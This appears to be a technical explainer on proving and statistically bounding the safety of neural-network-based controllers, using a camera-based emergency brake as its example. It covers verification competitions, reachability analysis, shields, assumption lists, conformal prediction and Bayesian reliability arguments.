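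*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 questions in all. Three tools resolved all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with a limit of 116 seconds per question; 139 of the properties held and 47 did not. Exact Count ran out of time on the ACAS Xu networks, but it measures the share of inputs that violate a property, which is harder than looking for a single violating input.

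The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the 3,373 questions in the main track. For two image classifiers with millions of weights, it solved 160 of 200 questions within 100 seconds each. Levy and Perl's limit of a few thousand neurons is therefore too low for questions about small changes to one given image. The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights, but some of the questions about it allow only a single pixel to change.

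These success rates depend on which questions the organisers and teams selected. Results for a set of image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify are a better guide for a developer. The most successful classifier labelled 83.5% of 10,000 small test photographs correctly. When every colour value could change by up to 2/255, α,β-CROWN could prove that the classifier's answer would stay correct for 66% of the 10,000. It ran out of time on another 6.6%, so even if it had proved all of those, more than a quarter of the photographs would have lacked a proof.

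A proof about small changes to recorded images also does not cover pedestrians who appear next year. One set of problems in the competition is closer to what the brake needs. A generator network draws a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, a second network estimates the distance from the image, and the tools check whether the estimate stays near the chosen value. The best tools answered 20 of the 21 questions, finding that eight properties held and 12 did not. The images are at most 64 pixels wide, and only four numbers besides the distance control what they show. Such a proof covers only the images that the generator can draw, so someone still has to argue that they resemble what a real camera records.

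### Proving the closed loop

Reachability analysis deals with what Katz and colleagues left out, the movement of the machine. Engineers call the machine under control the "plant". The analysis has four steps:

1. Describe all permitted starting states as a set, such as every speed up to 50 km/h with every distance beyond the trigger distance.
2. Calculate a set that contains every state the system can reach within a short time step, whatever the sensor error and deceleration are within their limits.
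3. Repeat from the new set until the car has stopped.
4. Check that none of the sets contains an unsafe state.

The exact set of states that a system can reach quickly becomes too complicated, so tools enclose it in simple shapes such as boxes. These shapes also contain states that the system can't reach. If they contain no unsafe state, the system is safe, but an unsafe state inside them may be a false alarm.

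For example, a car that brakes from 50 km/h at 7 m/s² stops in 13.8 metres. A crude analysis that uses steps of 0.1 seconds, and assumes the car keeps its speed from the start of each step until the end of that step, gives a stopping distance of 14.5 metres and reports a possible collision. Steps of 0.01 seconds reduce the excess from 70 cm to 7 cm, which the developer can cover by making the car brake that much earlier.

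If the controller is a network, the tool has to bound the network's output at every step, and the bounds get looser with each step. An alternative is to find a set of safe states that the system can never leave once it is inside. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 12 questions of this type. The networks had at most about 4,000 weights, and the systems had two to six state variables.

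The plant model may itself be an approximation. One set of competition problems concerns the stability of a small four-rotor drone. These problems avoid sines and cosines by replacing the equations of motion with a small neural network trained to imitate them. A proof about the network carries over to the drone only if the network approximates the drone's motion closely enough.

### Proving a guard

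When a component is too complex to verify, the developer can put a small program, often called a shield, between it and the machine. The shield checks each command and overrides the dangerous ones. For example, a learned planner might choose a car's speed in town traffic. Before passing on a command, the shield calculates whether the car could still stop in time if it followed the command for one cycle and then braked fully. If it could not, the shield brakes immediately.

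The proof shows three things: the car starts in a state from which it can stop in time, every command that the guard lets through leads to another such state, and emergency braking from any such state prevents the collision. The car can therefore always avoid the collision by braking, whatever the planner does. The planner can have billions of weights, and its developers can retrain it without repeating the proof.

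The guard uses the camera's distance estimate, so it protects against unsafe commands from the planner but not against a camera that misses a pedestrian. To protect against camera errors too, the developer could add a radar and always use the shorter of the two distances. The distance used is then too long only if both sensors overestimate, which is easy to prove. How often both overestimate is a statistical question. The car will also brake unnecessarily more often, because either sensor can now trigger the brakes.

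### How to list the assumptions

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, separate an abstract guarantee, which concerns a model, from an operational guarantee, which concerns the real system in its surroundings. They connect the two by the rule

abstract guarantee ∧ assumptions ⇒ operational guarantee.

They count a statement as an assumption only if an observation could show it to be false, which excludes phrases such as "the environment behaves reasonably". A developer should apply the same test to each entry while working through six headings:

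- **Specification.** Look for harmful behaviour that satisfies the property and for acceptable behaviour that violates it, as in the second row of the ACAS Xu table.
- **Environment model.** For every equation and range in the model, write down what the world must do to match it.
- **Sensor error.** For every quantity the program reads, state how far the reading may be from the truth, and in which direction. The brake's theorem requires an estimate within 50 cm, but its proof uses only the fact that the estimate is at most 50 cm too long. An estimate that is too short makes the car brake early.
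- **Timing.** State the longest delay, including lost data. If the camera takes 20 frames per second, one lost frame adds 0.05 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 69 cm. Li and colleagues cite a safety proof that makes such a limit explicit by allowing at most k missing measurements in any m in a row.
- **Arithmetic.** Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. The developer can bound the rounding error and add it to the safety margin.
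- **Tool correctness.** State which programs must work properly for the proof to be valid.

The competition's judges check each reported counterexample by running the network, but this run also rounds numbers, so a result close to the limit can depend on the software version. Ladner and colleagues used a single version to make the verdicts repeatable, but they acknowledge that this doesn't determine which verdict is right.

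Tool errors are common enough to deserve their own entry in the list of assumptions. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error, and an unfinished tool made 955, largely because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, made none.

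Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but there is no such simple check for a verdict that a property holds. An assessor can see whether a second, independently written tool gives the same verdict, or test the original tool on problems with known answers. The competition includes 100 such problems, half with a built-in violation. Some tools can also produce a proof that a separate program checks, and the organisers hope to require this eventually.

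The assessor should also check what a "holds" verdict means for each tool. SobolBox, another entrant, reports that a property holds when its sampling and search suggest that no violation exists, and its developer describes these verdicts as unsound. Two other entrants offer conformal prediction as an option for larger networks. Results obtained with that option are probabilistic and belong with the statistical evidence.

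### What published proofs assume

Li and colleagues examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees using grounded theory, a method that develops categories from the material instead of fixing them in advance. They marked the relevant passages, gave each assumption one or more of 14 labels, such as sensing or timing, and grouped the labels into four categories. To check consistency, they coded 10% to 20% of the sample twice.

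More than half of the labels (53.8%) concerned the model, while only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Safety was the most common guarantee. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance or feasibility guarantees. Li and colleagues had expected more perception assumptions behind safety guarantees, because errors such as missed obstacles can play a large part in unsafe behaviour. They conclude that authors often leave the connection between perception and safety unstated.

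That conclusion is plausible, but the counts alone don't establish it. A paper about a system without a camera has no perception assumption to state, and Li and colleagues note that some papers include perception implicitly in a larger model. The better-supported lesson for a developer is that a published proof may be a poor template for listing perception assumptions, which matter most for a camera-based brake.

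Their 14 labels work well as a second check on a list of assumptions. The label "human behaviour", for example, is a reminder that a driver may press the accelerator while the car is braking, which none of the brake's assumptions covers yet.

### The list for the brake

| Heading | Assumption | How to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Stopping short of the pedestrian is the right requirement, with a separate one for ghost braking | Judgement |
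| Environment | The pedestrian stands still and comes into view beyond the trigger distance | Measurement, from traffic recordings |
| Environment | The car travels at a steady speed of at most 50 km/h | Check during operation |
| Environment | The deceleration is at least 7 m/s² | Measurement; a check during operation comes too late, once braking has begun |
| Environment | The driver doesn't override the brake | Measurement; check during operation, from the pedal position |
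| Sensor error | The distance estimate is at most 50 cm too long | Measurement; partial check during operation, against a radar |
| Timing | Full braking begins within 0.3 seconds | Measurement; partial check during operation, from the times of the camera frames |
| Arithmetic | Rounding changes the trigger distance by at most 1 cm, which the developer adds to the margin | Measurement on a test bench, or a separate proof |
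| Tool correctness | The program in the car behaves like the proven controller | Measurement on a test bench |
| Tool correctness | The proof checker accepts only valid proofs | Judgement, supported by problems with known answers |
| The whole list | No other condition matters | Judgement |

A runtime monitor is a component that checks assumptions during operation. If it finds that one has failed, it triggers a safe response, such as slowing down or warning the driver. Assumptions that rest on judgement need an argument that an independent expert can examine.

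### A true theorem with an entry missing

The last row of the table is false. The controller calculates the trigger distance from the car's speed v, which the theorem treats as exact, but a real controller reads v from a sensor in the wheels. If the owner fits tyres that are 5% larger, the car travels further with each turn of the wheels, and the sensor reports about 47.5 km/h at a true speed of 50 km/h.

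The controller therefore brakes at an estimated distance of 16.9 metres instead of 18.4. With an estimate 50 cm too long, a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s², every assumption in the table except the last still holds. The car is then 1.6 metres short of the distance it needs to stop, and it hits the pedestrian at about 17 km/h. The theorem is still true because the controller in its model uses the exact speed.

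The developer can find this gap by taking each symbol in the controller's formula and asking where the program gets its value. More camera tests or a second proof checker wouldn't reveal it. The developer then adds "the measured speed is at most 5% too low" to the list of assumptions. To allow for this error, the controller has to divide the measured speed by 0.95, so at a reading of 50 km/h it brakes 1.7 metres earlier. Testers can measure the sensor's error on a track, and a runtime monitor can compare the reading with satellite positioning.

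## Bounding how often a proof's assumptions fail

The developer needs to measure how often most of the assumptions on the brake's list fail. A short argument can then turn the result into an upper limit on the probability of a collision, without a proof about the camera.

### The central result

The brake can fail only when at least one of the theorem's assumptions fails. The bad encounters are therefore a subset of the encounters with a failed assumption, and a subset can't be more probable than the whole:

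P(unsafe) ≤ P(A fails).

A stands for all the assumptions together, including the condition that the encounter is one the theorem covers. Testers can count failures of A instead of collisions. Their method calculates a limit p from each test campaign, and P(A fails) is at most p in at least a share 1 − α of all possible campaigns. In those campaigns P(unsafe) is also at most p, so the limit applies to unsafe outcomes with the same confidence, 1 − α. Using the proof doesn't reduce the confidence, because the proof is the same in every campaign.

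Written out in full, the result has one probability inside another:

Pr over test campaigns [ Pr over encounters (unsafe) ≤ p ] ≥ 1 − α.

The inner probability describes the encounters that cars will have on the road, and the outer one describes the test campaign, which took place once and gave either a correct limit or a wrong one. Suppose p = 0.001 and α = 0.05. If the limit is correct, at most one encounter in 1,000 ends in a collision, but if it is wrong, it is wrong for every car of that model, and the true rate could be anything above one in 1,000. Multiplying 0.999 by 0.95 to report a 94.9% probability of safety would therefore mislead an authority into expecting about one encounter in 20 to end in a collision.

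More tests can lower α, but reducing the brake's true failure rate requires improving the brake.

Neither number covers assumptions missing from the list. In the case of the oversized tyres, testers who checked only the listed assumptions would have recorded that they all held, even though the car hit the pedestrian.

### The brake's numbers

Suppose the developer enlarges the margin for the camera from 50 cm to 2 metres. At 50 km/h the car then brakes at an estimated 19.9 metres instead of 18.4. It will sometimes brake for people who would have stepped aside in time, but the camera's error will exceed the new limit less often. The theorem then guarantees that the car stops if the distance error stays within 2 metres and grip and speed stay in the range the model covers. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that everything else on the list holds.

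The target is at most one failure in 1,000 encounters, at 95% confidence. The developer can bound how often each of the two assumptions fails and add the limits. For example, limits of 8 × 10⁻⁴ for the distance estimate and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for grip and speed add up to 10⁻³. Either limit could be wrong, so each is set at 97.5% confidence to give at least 95% confidence that both are right. The union bound justifies adding the two limits and adding their 2.5% chances of error, even if rain makes the camera and the tyres fail together.

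| Plan | What testers check | Limit and confidence | Failure-free trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Distance error | 8 × 10⁻⁴ at 97.5% | 4,610 |
| Separate | Grip and speed | 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 97.5% | 18,443 |
| Joint | Both, in the same encounters | 10⁻³ at 95% | 2,995 |
| End to end | Whether the car stops in time | 10⁻³ at 95% | 2,995 |

The joint plan needs far fewer encounters because testers count a single event, "at least one assumption failed", so they don't have to divide either the limit or α. They could add the other assumptions on the list without needing more encounters, although each added assumption is another that could fail during testing and end the brake's record of no failures.

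The separate plan is still useful when one campaign can't measure everything. A recording of a pedestrian on a crossing shows how large the camera's error was, but it shows the grip only if the car braked hard. The developer can measure grip in 18,443 stops on empty roads, or take the figure from an earlier model with the same tyres and brakes. The stops must be spread across the kinds of road in the same proportions as pedestrian encounters, so a test track or a motorway won't do. To carry out the joint plan safely, the test driver could wait until the pedestrian has gone and then brake hard at the same spot.

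### What the proof adds to an end-to-end test

The end-to-end test also needs 2,995 encounters, because the number depends only on the limit and the confidence level. The proof doesn't reduce this number, but it lets testers count violations of its assumptions without needing crashes to occur.

A developer can test the assumption about distance by running the camera in a car that a person drives, while a reference sensor records the true distance. In an end-to-end test, the car itself must brake for something, and a failure is a collision with it. The car in the running example meets a pedestrian in its path once in 50 hours, so 2,995 encounters take about 150,000 hours of driving, which about 375 ordinary cars would complete in a year. The recordings also contain the size of each error. If many estimates are wrong by 1.8 or 1.9 metres, the camera is close to its limit, and the developer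 could not learn this from a series of successful stops.

Counting violations is stricter than counting collisions. Suppose the camera exceeds the 2-metre limit in one encounter in 500, but the car still stops in time in nine out of ten of those. The brake fails once in 5,000 encounters, a fifth of the rate its target allows. It would have a 55% chance of passing the end-to-end test with no failures, but only a 0.25% chance of passing the test of the proof's assumptions.

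A developer in this position can prove a more tolerant theorem. If the car starts braking 69 cm earlier, it has time to wait for one more camera frame. The proof then needs to assume only that two bad frames never occur in a row, so encounters with isolated errors no longer count as violations.

Another advantage of the end-to-end test is that it doesn't depend on the list of assumptions, as even an improved theorem would, so it would count the collision caused by the oversized tyres.

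### When the controller changes

A developer who relies on end-to-end testing must start the tests over when the controller is replaced. With a proof, the developer may be able to prove the theorem again for the new controller and keep the evidence about the camera, but only if the new controller does not change the camera's errors.

The controller often changes what the camera sees. A controller that brakes in several short bursts makes the front of the car dip, so the camera sees more road and less of the pedestrian. A planner that drives closer to parked cars will meet more people who are half hidden. The emergency brake is a favourable case because the estimates that matter are made before it acts. But human drivers usually slow down well before the automatic brake would act, so recordings from ordinary cars contain few images taken at full speed with a pedestrian 20 metres away. Testers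 have to produce those images with a dummy.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, distinguish two kinds of change. In what they call control-based shift, a new controller may alter how often the system visits each state, but the probability of each camera error in a given state stays the same. In a deployment shift, the error probabilities within a state also change, for example because of fog or a new type of lens. Bounds on the error probabilities in each state remain valid under control-based shift but not under deployment shift.

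Suppose, for example, that the assumptions fail in at most 0.0005 of encounters below 30 km/h and in at most 0.004 of those above it. If 90% of encounters are slow, the overall limit is 0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.00085, which meets the target. If a new controller drives faster and the share of fast encounters doubles to 20%, the overall limit rises to 0.0012, which misses the target. The developer can calculate this from the same two limits, without a new test.

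This flexibility requires more testing at the start. Establishing the two limits at 97.5% confidence each requires 7,376 slow and 921 fast encounters without a violation, a total of 8,297 instead of 2,995. Speed must also be the only difference in the new controller that affects the camera. If the car now drives closer to parked cars as well, neither limit applies.

### From single steps to whole journeys

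The calculations so far count whole encounters. Many published methods instead guarantee safety for each time step, and these guarantees weaken quickly over many steps. Suppose a system that has been safe so far stays safe in the next step with a probability of at least 0.999. The guarantee for 1,000 steps, which take 50 seconds at 20 frames per second, is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If 0.999 is only an average over everything that could have happened before each step, the developer has to use the union bound, which limits the failure probability to 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 and therefore guarantees nothing.

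These are lower limits on safety. As with the camera's errors per frame, the real system may be far safer if the bad steps cluster in a few journeys.

For a guarantee of 0.999 over all 1,000 steps, the failure probability per step has to be about one in a million. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about three million independent steps without a failure. Running 2,995 complete journeys without a failure takes about as many steps and supports the same guarantee, but only the journeys have to be independent of each other.

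Some systems, such as lane keeping, have no natural unit like an encounter or a journey, so their developers have to choose a horizon, such as an hour. Even the brake's limit covers only one encounter. A car with eight encounters a year has 120 in 15 years, and with a limit of one failure in 1,000 encounters, the probability of at least one failure over those years could be as high as 12%.

### Error limits that vary with the situation

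The brake's theorem uses one error limit for every situation. Proofs about camera-based systems often do this, and *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) criticises such guarantees for depending on rigid assumptions like a bounded error. A camera's error is probably larger for a pedestrian at 60 metres than for one at 20 metres. A single limit has to cover the largest error, even though an error at 60 metres does no harm.

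In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use a more flexible assumption called a perception contract. For every true state x, the contract M(x) lists the estimates that the network may produce. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state x, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- **Correctness:** if the controller receives any estimate from M(x), the system stays in its safe set.

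Correctness is a theorem of the form "A implies S", where the assumption A is conformance. The network is too complicated for developers to prove conformance, so they use data to check conformance instead.

Miao and colleagues also used the contract in reverse while the car was driving. They trained a second network to infer which true states could have produced a given estimate. The controller then acts on the riskiest of these states, such as the shortest plausible distance to the car ahead. They simulated a camera-based cruise control in varied weather and collected 45 scenarios in which the original system became unsafe. Their correction kept the car safe in 33 of them, and journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the other 12 failures to incomplete conformance. The experiment shows how much safety depends on conformance, but it doesn't bound how often conformance fails,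 because all 45 scenarios were chosen because the original system had become unsafe.

Geng and colleagues do calculate error limits from data. Their method, published in December 2025, combines conformal prediction with reachability analysis:

1. Record complete runs of the system with its final controller, including the true states and the network's estimates.
2. Divide the possible states into regions, and give each region i a share αᵢ of the permitted failures, so that the shares add up to α.
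3. For each run that passes through a region, take the largest error made there. Conformal prediction turns these errors into a limit for the region.
4. Calculate all the states the system can reach if the error stays within each region's limit.

By the union bound, a new run stays within all the limits with probability at least 1 − α, and the proof in the last step applies to any run that does. This is the central result with "the error stays within the regional limits" as the assumption.

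The region boundaries make a great difference. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best solutions found so far, searches for boundaries and shares that keep the limits small where the system spends most of its time. The search gives extra weight to early steps, because an error there makes all later sets larger. Geng and colleagues ran the search on one set of runs and calculated the limits from another, which avoids tuning on the test set.

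They tried the method on two simulated systems, with α = 5% in both.

| | Mountain Car | Racing car |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Climb a hill with a weak engine by first gaining momentum | Take a corner in a corridor at one-tenth scale |
| What the network estimates | Position, from a blurred image | Direction and distance from the ideal line, from a laser scan |
| Length of a run | 90 steps | 50 steps |
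| Runs for the search, the limits and the final test | 500, 1,500 and 2,000 | 1,000, 1,000 and 2,000 |
| Result with regional limits | Total width of the reachable sets 4.36 | At least 21.1 cm from the walls |
| Best result with limits that vary by time step | Total width 5.51 | At least 20.0 cm from the walls |
| Test runs that stayed within the regional limits | 95.2% | 97.4% |

For Mountain Car, the reachable sets with seven regions were 21% smaller than the rival method's, but the proof took 256 hours of computing instead of 48. With only two regions, they were much larger than the rival method's. The gain for the racing car was about a centimetre.

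The racing car's controller always steers fully left or fully right, so the analysis has to follow both possibilities whenever the error limits allow either direction. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches by enclosing them in one larger set. With at most 25 branches, one of their configurations took 49 hours and guaranteed a distance of 9 cm from the walls. With 100 branches, it took 109 hours and guaranteed 21 cm, and allowing more branches didn't increase the distance.

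Geng and colleagues trained the Mountain Car network on sharp images and then ran it on blurred ones, which they describe as a test under distribution shift. But the runs used to set the limits were also blurred. The study therefore shows that the method can handle a network that performs badly, but it does not show that the limits would hold if the images became worse after calibration.

A failure share of 5% is also 50 times the brake's target of one in 1,000. Split equally among seven regions, that target would allow each region a failure share of only one in 7,000. Conformal prediction would then need at least 6,999 runs through every region to give any limit.

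Conformal prediction's guarantee is an average over calibration sets, so it also combines the two probabilities that the brake's calculation keeps separate. With 1,500 runs and a 5% share, this matters little, because the share of new runs that stay below a single limit would usually be within about one percentage point of 95%. It matters much more at a share of one in 1,000, as in the earlier example with 999 encounters.

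### A shield that allows for camera errors

The shield described earlier blocks dangerous commands but can't protect against a camera that misses a pedestrian. In April 2026, Scarbro and Mangal proposed a shield that accounts for how often the camera is wrong.

They model the system as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The system moves between a finite number of states with known probabilities, and the controller never sees the state itself, only the network's report of it. The "interval" in their title refers to the network's error probabilities, for which they use ranges instead of single numbers. The method has four steps:

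1. From labelled data, calculate a range for the probability of each report in each true state, using the Clopper–Pearson method. By the union bound, all the ranges are correct together with confidence λ.
2. For each true state, list the actions after which the system stays in the safe set with a probability of at least γ.
3. During operation, keep track of how probable each state is after all the reports so far. Because the error probabilities are ranges, these probabilities are ranges too.
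4. Allow an action only if it is on the list for the true state with a probability of at least β, even in the worst case within the ranges.

One of their examples has two states and is easy to restate for the brake. Suppose the road is empty with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The camera reports "empty" with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 if the road is empty, and of 0.2 to 0.4 if a pedestrian is there. Now it reports "empty". In the worst case, the probability that the road really is empty is

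(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54.

In the best case it is 0.87. Driving on is safe only if the road is empty, so a shield with β = 0.5 allows it but one with β = 0.6 does not.

The guarantee for H steps has the same nested form as the brake's:

Pr over training data [ Pr over operation (safe for H steps) ≥ (βγ)ᴴ ] ≥ λ.

The outer probability again concerns the data, and the inner one concerns the system in use. Collecting more data can raise λ or narrow the ranges, but it doesn't stop (βγ)ᴴ from shrinking with every step.

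Scarbro and Mangal simulated an aircraft that must follow the centre line of a runway and a robot that must avoid obstacles on a grid. They ran each setting 200 times, with error probabilities drawn at random from the ranges. In both problems, γ was 1.

| Problem | β | Steps | Guaranteed probability of staying safe | Runs without a failure | Runs in which the shield blocked every action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
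| Aircraft | 0.90 | 20 | 12% | 75% | 22% |
| Aircraft | 0.95 | 20 | 36% | 66% | 27% |
| Robot | 0.90 | 25 | 7% | 88% | 71% |
| Robot | 0.95 | 25 | 28% | 94% | 81% |

The guarantee held in every row but was far below what the system achieved. The runs without a failure include those in which the shield left the system no permitted action, and for the robot most were of this kind. On two larger problems, with 82 and 344 states, the calculation was too slow to use. Guaranteeing a probability of 0.999 over 20 steps would require a β of 0.99995, a level of certainty that few cameras could give a shield.

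The method's strength is that it assigns error probabilities to individual states, so they remain valid when a new controller visits the states in different proportions. Scarbro and Mangal also present the ranges as protection against deployment shift, but this is harder to accept because the width of a Clopper–Pearson range depends on how much data the developer collected. A million clear-weather images would give very narrow ranges, which offer almost no protection in fog.

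Persistent errors are a more serious problem for a camera. The model assumes that reports are independent of each other, given the true state. In the two-state example, ten "empty" reports in a row raise the worst-case probability of an empty road from 0.4 to more than 0.99. But if the camera fails to recognise a wheelchair user, it will probably fail in all ten frames, and each repeated error raises the probability that the shield assigns to an empty road. The developer could reduce this effect by treating all the frames of an encounter as one report.

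### Unlimited time

A guarantee that shrinks with every step eventually reaches zero, so it can't show that a system will stay safe indefinitely. In *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) show when a guarantee of indefinite safety is possible. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for a result about a probability that itself holds only with some probability.

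Wu and colleagues prove that a system can have a positive probability of staying safe forever only if its safe region contains a robust invariant set, which is a set of states that no disturbance can make the system leave. Otherwise, from every safe state, some sequence of disturbances leads out of the safe region, and given unlimited time, one of those sequences will occur.

The developer first computes a robust invariant set by proof, which requires no data. The developer then uses samples of the disturbance to show that the system reaches this set within K steps and stays safe on the way. If each step goes as planned with a probability of at least 1 − ε, the system reaches the set with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. The proof covers all later steps, so this bound does not fall as the system keeps running.

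To show that each step goes as planned, the developer fits a function that must grow by a fixed factor at every step until the system enters the set. For confidence 1 − δ, the number of disturbance samples has to be at least

(2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m),

where m is the number of coefficients that the developer adjusts. The version that Wu and colleagues implemented needs one more coefficient.

In Wu and colleagues' first example, a system with two variables has to stay inside a circle. The robust invariant set covers only 10% of the circle. With ε = 0.03 and 99.9% confidence, their method gave a guarantee for 87% of it, although the guaranteed probability is low near the edge. From one starting point, the system needs at most two steps to reach the set, so it stays safe forever with a probability of at least 0.97², or about 0.94. An earlier method, which covers only a limited number of steps, guarantees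 a probability of only 0.97ᴷ over K steps, which is below 5% after 100 steps. The newer method gave similar improvements on nine small systems, the largest with six variables.

A higher guarantee takes many more samples. A guarantee of 0.999 in two steps needs an ε of 0.0005. For a full fourth-degree polynomial in two variables, which has 15 coefficients, the formula then requires 75,983 samples at 95% confidence.

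The result also depends on several conditions:

- The developer knows the system's equations of motion, and they are continuous.
- The disturbances are independent from step to step and always follow the same distribution, which may be unknown.
- They stay within a known, bounded range, and every part of that range has some chance of occurring.
- The safe region contains a robust invariant set, and the developer can find one.

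The brake meets the last condition, since a car that has stopped short of the pedestrian stays there as long as the controller holds the brakes, whatever the camera reports next. But the camera's errors violate the conditions on disturbances, because a misjudged distance tends to persist from one frame to the next, and missing a pedestrian altogether isn't an error of any bounded size. The method is better suited to disturbances such as electronic noise in a wheel sensor. For the camera, counting whole encounters is still sounder, because it requires independence only between encounters and sets no limit on how large an error can be.

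## Using proof and testing to support the same claim

So far, the theorem has covered every encounter in which its assumptions hold, and the tests have measured how often those assumptions fail. A developer can also use both to support a single claim, for example that a component never fails dangerously. A successful proof raises an assessor's belief that the component has no dangerous fault, and a record of failure-free operation raises it further. Britain's nuclear regulator requires both kinds of evidence without giving a formula for combining them. Bayesian methods provide one, but the assessor has to express the belief that the proof justifies as a probability.

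### The probability of perfection

The probability of perfection is the degree of belief that a component has no fault that could ever cause a failure of a stated kind. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, prefer "perfection" to "correctness" because engineers judge correctness against detailed written requirements, which are often wrong. Perfection concerns only the critical failures, so the brake's controller would be perfect if nothing in its design could ever make the car stop too late, even if it sometimes logged the wrong time.

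A proof doesn't raise this probability to 1, because an assumption may be false or missing from the list. The controller whose vehicle hit the pedestrian while running on oversized tyres had a valid proof but wasn't perfect. Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple component that engineers have analysed thoroughly, but they concede that nobody has experience in assessing such numbers.

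Confidence that a system is perfect is especially useful when the system will be in service for a long time. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) considers a system that will face 10,000 demands. An assessor who is 90% sure that the system is perfect can be at least 90% sure that it will never fail, however long it runs. Without that belief, the assessor would need to show a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000 per demand, which takes about 300,000 failure-free tests at 95% confidence. The belief also still holds if the operational profile changes, as long as the range of possible demands and the required responses stay the same.

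Few authorities would accept software based only on the belief that it is probably perfect. If an aircraft's software is perfect with 90% probability but otherwise fails on one flight in 100, passengers face a 10% chance of flying in a very dangerous aircraft. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore want tests to show that the software would be fairly reliable even if it did contain a fault.

### A complex channel backed by a simple one

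Littlewood and Rushby's work grew out of the assessment of the two protection systems at the Sizewell B reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that it was free of faults. Someone might make that claim about the secondary system, which uses simple hardware. Engineers call such systems "channels", and the reactor lacks protection only if both fail on the same demand.

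Multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, but some demands are harder than others for any design. Suppose two camera systems each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and all their misses occur in the 1% of encounters with low sun. Each then misses one pedestrian in ten in low sun. Even if their misses within low sun are independent, both systems miss the same pedestrian in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times the 1 in 1,000,000 obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates.

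Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by replacing the simple channel's failure probability with its probability of imperfection. Let f be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and i the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails on a demand only if both channels fail.
2. A perfect channel never fails, so both can fail only if the simple channel is imperfect.
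3. In the worst case, an imperfect simple channel fails on every demand that defeats the complex one.
4. The simple channel is either perfect or imperfect for good, whatever the demand. If f is known, learning that the simple channel is imperfect therefore doesn't change the probability that the complex channel fails on this demand.

It follows that

P(system fails) ≤ P(complex channel fails and simple channel is imperfect) = f × i.

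With f = 1 in 1,000 and i = 1 in 100, the system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands. The third step already allows for the worst possible dependence between failures, so difficult demands can't raise this bound. However, the developer has to support a more demanding claim about the simple channel, because a fault that would cause one failure in a million years makes the channel imperfect even though it hardly affects the failure rate.

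### Uncertainty about both numbers

The product is a valid limit if f and i are known, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. Suppose the assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the requirements well or badly. If they understood them well, f is 0.0002 and i is 0.002. If they understood them badly, f is 0.0018 and i is 0.018. The averages are again 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the average of the two products is 1.64 × 10⁻⁵, 64% more than the product of the averages. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that the formula accounts for dependence between the failures but not between the beliefs.

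Littlewood and Rushby propose to set aside a probability C for mistakes that affect both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, and to assume that the system always fails if there is one. The limit becomes

C + (1 − C) × f × i,

where f and i are now the assessor's average beliefs if no such mistake exists. With C = 10⁻⁵ and the earlier values for f and i, the limit is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Better channels would hardly help. If f and i were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 10⁻⁸, but the limit would still be just over 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby chose 10⁻⁵ because British assessors commonly refuse to accept claims below about that level for any system.

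Littlewood and Povyakalo's rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", needs no assumption about how the beliefs are linked. An assessor who is 95% sure that f is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure that i is too, can be 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. Adding the doubts is an application of the union bound. The rule sets no limit on the failure probability in the remaining 15% of cases, so the probability of failure that a passenger should expect could be higher than 10⁻⁸.

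### Conservative Bayesian inference

Testing can strengthen a belief that a component is perfect. In Bayesian updating, the assessor multiplies the belief in each possible failure probability by the chance that a component with that failure probability would have produced the observed record, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This requires a belief about every possible failure probability, but the assessor can seldom defend more than one or two numbers. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the beliefs that the assessor can defend and assumes the worst case for the rest.

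Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a component is perfect and has no opinion about how often it would fail if it isn't. The component then handles 1,000 demands without a failure, and the assessor wants to know how likely it is to handle the next 1,000 as well. The calculation assumes that the demands are independent, so correlated tests would weaken it, as they weaken a confidence bound.

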